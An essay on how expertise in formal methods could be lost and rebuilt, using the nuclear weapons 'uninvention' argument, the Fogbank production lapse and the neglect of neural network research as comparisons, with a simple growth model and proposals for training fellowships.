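If novices stop practising what today's specialists know, some of that skill will disappear. How much this matters depends on how long it would take, and how much it would cost, to restore the expertise from the people, documents and tools that are left. A field that grows by 7 per cent a year takes about ten years to go from 500 specialists to 1,000, but about 34 years if it starts with 100.

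### What lasts without practitioners

Written knowledge is the hardest kind to lose, and formal methods has a lot of it. A proof in Rocq or Lean records every step, and anyone can download many of the best tools and proofs, including seL4's. But people also have to know that they need this knowledge. University libraries had plenty of textbooks on first-order logic, but by Darwiche's account, AI researchers who attached probabilities to logic did naive work because they lacked that background.

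Tools need more care. Copying a proof assistant is free, but old proofs often fail in new versions, as happened in Anthropic's Fermat project after one upgrade. An archive can store the old program with the proof, which preserves the result but leaves it awkward to build on. Knowledge bases go out of date as their subjects advance. A medical ontology from 1995, for example, contains none of the drugs discovered since.

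Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and haven't fully written down. MacKenzie's example in *Knowing Machines* is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but can't put into words. In formal methods, it includes a sense of whether a solver has timed out because a statement is false or only because it is hard to prove.

Tacit knowledge can die with the people who have it. Others can sometimes recreate it, as archaeologists have done with the making of Stone Age flint tools, but they have to work by trial and error. They also can't be sure that their method is the original one.

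### Forgetting how to build the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, though people often say this is impossible. If designers stopped work for about two generations, the physics would survive in textbooks, but their successors would have to reinvent much of the engineering.

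Some of the evidence comes from the original atomic bomb project. By early 1943, physicists understood the principles of the bomb well enough to teach them to new recruits in five lectures. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, had expected that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could handle the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Staff had to learn, for example, how to mould explosives without cracks or bubbles.

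Later teams had trouble building an atomic bomb even with a design to copy. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recount that the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description in June 1945. The Soviet copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the war had devastated the country and making plutonium took a massive effort. But Britain also took longer than the United States, even though several British scientists had worked on the first bomb.

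MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of the American weapons laboratories. The designers said their computer programs, some a million lines long, still left out important physics. A new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. One of those interviewed had tried to write a classified textbook and failed because the subject was "too dynamic". People may exaggerate how hard their own craft is to learn, but the designers' accounts fit the history. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes both archives and changes to its weapons training, so the laboratory apparently doesn't think documents are enough.

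MacKenzie gives three good reasons not to take the argument too far. A new team would know that a bomb is possible. It could borrow skills from nuclear power and conventional explosives. It might also manage with a crude design that needs much less development.

An American experiment in the 1960s supports this caution. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one using only unclassified information. They produced a credible design in about three years, though they never had to build it.

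Formal methods should be much easier to recover than bomb design. Hardly any of the field is secret, and a student can check a hundred attempted proofs in a day for almost nothing, while weapons designers had to wait for rare and expensive nuclear tests. The Livermore experiment is also more encouraging for verification than for bombs, because a written proof is the finished product, while a bomb designed on paper still has to be built.

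Specifications are closer to the weapons case, because a checker can't determine whether a specification is the right one. In 1958 the United States stopped nuclear tests for three years, and some senior designers left. Those who remained increasingly trusted their computer programs. A later test showed that the programs had severely underestimated how ageing affected many weapons. Verification teams could become overconfident in the same way if their experienced members left.

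### Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. The United States stopped making it around 1990 and decided in 2000 to start again. According to a 2009 report by GAO, the US government's audit office, almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left by 2000. The agency in charge of warheads, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), had kept few records. The only original facility left was a small pilot plant.

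NNSA had recognised the problem and allowed two years to relearn the process. But the new factory opened about a year late, and the agency did less work at the pilot plant than planned because it moved the money to other programmes. It also put off developing a substitute, since it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could again. In March 2007 it found problems in the final batches, and an emergency effort didn't fix them in time.

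The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The extra cost was $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby.

The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That’s So Secret Nobody Can* summarises a Los Alamos journal's explanation of the cause of the problem. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but their Fogbank lacked an impurity in the original that the warheads needed, so they had to change the process to put it back. If the original makers never realised that the impurity mattered, better records or a retired expert might not have helped.

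It is disputed whether this was a case of lost expertise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces the agency's denial that it forgot the recipe. NNSA said the difficulty was building a new production line after experienced staff had retired. The Center itself blames bad management, and GAO's timeline partly supports this, because the factory's delay almost exactly matched the programme's. The two explanations are compatible, because NNSA had lost some knowledge and planned enough time to regain it, then wasted half of that time.

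The gap in production lasted a little under twenty years, well short of two generations. Recovery was fairly cheap at $69 million, about 2 per cent of the W76 programme's estimated cost of $3.1 billion.

A verified system whose builders have all left would be in a better state than Fogbank was. The new team would have the code, the specification and a proof that a computer can recheck. But the system might depend on something that nobody wrote down, such as the timing of an old chip. If the team moved the system to a faster chip, the proof could still pass while the system failed. A hospital's knowledge base could have a similar problem if its makers had a good reason to leave out a distinction but never recorded that reason.

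### The people who kept neural networks going

Neural network research was itself once neglected. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, traces its decline to a dispute over the perceptron, an early network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book about what single-layer perceptrons can't do. Many researchers took it as proof that all neural networks were a dead end, although the theorems didn't cover networks with several layers.

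By then, two other leading American groups had given up on neural networks. Rosenblatt carried on, but his funding ran out after Congress restricted military money to research with direct military relevance, and he died in 1971. His last perceptron, Tobermory, filled a large room and was meant to see, hear and speak. Olazaran found that information about these late projects was "deeply buried", so some of the work was effectively lost.

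Olazaran names a dozen people who continued neural network research in the 1970s, five in Europe, five in the United States and two in Japan, and says the list is incomplete. Many of them moved from AI into neuroscience and psychology, where they presumably faced less competition from symbolic AI. Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw modelled how connections form in the brain, and James Anderson and Teuvo Kohonen studied memory.

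Many of these researchers barely knew one another's work. In 1979 Anderson and Geoffrey Hinton held a small meeting in La Jolla, California, because, as Anderson told Olazaran, "people were really doing the same thing, but they didn't know it". A research group developed from these contacts. It published two influential volumes in 1986 and brought neural networks back into AI, helped by growing interest in parallel computers and by symbolic AI's difficulties with speech and pattern recognition.

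A few dozen people at most had kept the field alive for 17 years. Their expertise was necessary for what followed, but deep learning also needed large datasets and graphics chips that the researchers of 1986 didn't have, and it took another 26 years to become dominant.

In a later article, Olazaran argues that the official story, in which the 1969 book showed that neural networks had to be abandoned, resulted from symbolic AI's rise. Researchers rewrote that story after the revival of neural networks. This is a good reason to be careful with today's official story about symbolic AI, whose failures as a route to general intelligence are weak evidence of how useful it is for writing specifications.

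Knowledge representation is the field that most resembles neural network research in the 1970s. Its papers are public, it has lost standing in AI departments, and many of its ideas survive in databases and medicine. The people who maintain medical ontologies and those who write rules for AI agents may have a lot in common without knowing it. Another meeting like the one in La Jolla could bring them together and would cost very little.

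Formal methods is in a stronger position than knowledge representation because it has paying customers and many more specialists. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) describes a weapons capability as a network of materials, skills, meanings and institutions, all of which must be dismantled before disarmament is hard to reverse. By that standard, neither field is close to an irreversible loss, since both still have conferences, textbooks, software and people who can teach.

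### How quickly a field can grow

An invented field shows how much depends on the people who teach. It has 1,000 specialists, 200 of whom supervise doctoral students. Each supervisor produces one graduate every two years, and 3 per cent of all specialists leave each year. In the first year, the field gains

200 / 2 − 0.03 × 1,000 = 70 people,

which is 7 per cent. If a fifth of the graduates become supervisors, the number of supervisors also grows by 7 per cent a year, and the field doubles in about ten years.

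Suppose that companies hire half the supervisors, who remain specialists but stop teaching. Universities then produce 50 graduates a year instead of 100, and the field grows by only 2 per cent. In reality, graduate numbers would fall a few years later. The damage lasts because some of the missing graduates would have become supervisors. If a fifth of graduates still become supervisors, the universities need ten years to get back to 200 supervisors, and the field needs about 18 years to double.

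Companies could more than make up for this by training people themselves. Suppose every specialist who isn't a supervisor turns one software engineer into a specialist every ten years. With half the supervisors gone, the other 900 specialists would train 90 people in the first year, nearly as many as the universities produced before.

| | New specialists in the first year | Total after 10 years | Total after 20 years |
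|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors stay at universities | 100 | 1,970 | 3,870 |
| Companies hire half of them | 50 | 1,350 | 2,210 |
| Companies hire half, and specialists outside universities train engineers | 140 | 2,700 | 6,760 |

The last row is optimistic because it depends on the engineers becoming as good as people with doctorates and on companies paying for training that may benefit their competitors. But most specialists in this field don't supervise students, so even a little teaching by each of them has a large effect. When companies hire professors, the harm is greatest if the professors stop passing on what they know.

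Funding more doctorates rebuilds expertise slowly. Suppose a funder supports 20 additional students starting each year, a doctorate takes five years, and each student costs $100,000 a year. The funder will have spent $30 million by the time the first 20 graduate. After that, 20 specialists will graduate each year for $10 million, or $500,000 each.

The supervisors also need time for the extra students. With 200 supervisors, the average would rise from 2.5 students each to 3. If companies had already hired half of the supervisors, the remaining 100 would need to take an average of 3.5 each. A funder that wants more specialists within two years therefore has to try something other than doctorates.

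### Weeks, months or years

Some skills take only weeks to learn. In 2015, engineers at Amazon reported that colleagues at every level had learned TLA+ from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks. TLA+ is one of the easier formal methods to start with, because the engineer doesn't have to write a proof. The engineers also understood the systems they were describing, whereas a recent logic graduate would not.

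Mathematicians can learn proof assistants quickly too. Terence Tao began learning Lean in autumn 2023, and by early December he had helped lead a group that formalised a new theorem in three weeks. Tao is one of the world's leading mathematicians, however, and experienced Lean users did much of the work. Mathematicians who move into software verification also have to learn what can go wrong with a computer. That may take longer than learning Lean, especially now that AI agents can write most of the proofs.

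*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* proposes several ways to train people quickly. The most ambitious is a worldwide fellowship modelled on MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. Fellows would build tools, use them on critical infrastructure and take their expertise home. The post proposes sites on several continents, perhaps in Cambridge, Cape Town, Hong Kong and Berkeley, because banks and hospitals in Morocco, India and Mexico will face AI-assisted attacks just as American ones will.

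The post also suggests a two- to three-month online course for software engineers, and a school where formal methods researchers would learn about AI safety and how to work with AI agents. The school wouldn't add specialists, but it could quickly make existing ones more productive. Under another proposal, companies and cities could apply for a few visiting experts to make one of their systems more secure. This would mainly fix software, but it could also pass on tacit knowledge if the organisation's own engineers worked beside the visitors.

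The hardest part may be finding someone to lead this work. According to the post, the most senior people in the field would probably be nearly impossible to recruit quickly, partly because many are sceptical of AI. It suggests younger but established professors as the best choice, but they can't easily leave their universities. Doctoral students are easier to hire but lack experience and connections.

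Recruiting professors also reduces the number of students they can train, which is easy to overlook. In the invented field, a fellowship that took ten supervisors away from their students would leave the field with five fewer graduates a year. It would have to produce at least five equally good specialists a year to replace them. Part-time mentoring would avoid most of this loss.

Chlipala, the MIT computer scientist, replied to the post that ordinary university groups are already good at building tools and training people. He would bet that single American research groups produce more people who are "very well-trained for this task" than all AI safety fellowships combined. He added that more investment could change this, and that academic funding problems give donors an opportunity. The post's author agreed about the value of universities.

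Chlipala offered this as a bet and gave no figures. He runs such a group and invited funders to contact him, while the post's author helped to create a fellowship in this area. Still, Chlipala could quite plausibly win. If a group produces one graduate a year, he wins as long as the fellowships together produce fewer than one person a year with comparable training. Most AI safety fellowships don't teach formal methods and last only a few months, so they may well produce fewer. But their results would be weak evidence of how well a fellowship designed for the purpose would do.

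A fellowship can be worth the money even if few of its fellows become specialists. Suppose a three-month place costs $40,000 and training a specialist through a doctorate costs $500,000. The fellowship is then cheaper per specialist if more than 8 per cent of fellows eventually become as good as those with doctorates. This calculation omits the cost of later training, which could be large because fellows would still need years of practice beside experts, and the benefit of getting some useful work from them much sooner.

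Existing programmes provide some data on the jobs their participants go on to do, but even perfect data on jobs wouldn't show whether they can judge a specification, which is the information needed here. In a 2024 survey by MATS, most of the former participants who replied said they were working on AI alignment. People who had left the field were probably less likely to reply, and some of those who stayed would have entered it without the programme.

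A funder could test that directly. Two years after a course, it could give former participants several specifications, some with deliberate gaps, and count the gaps they find. It could give the same test to applicants who narrowly missed a place, to estimate how much the course helped, and to doctoral students for comparison. Each specification should come from a real system in a field the person knows, because a hospital engineer may spot a missing rule about patient records that an expert in logic would overlook.
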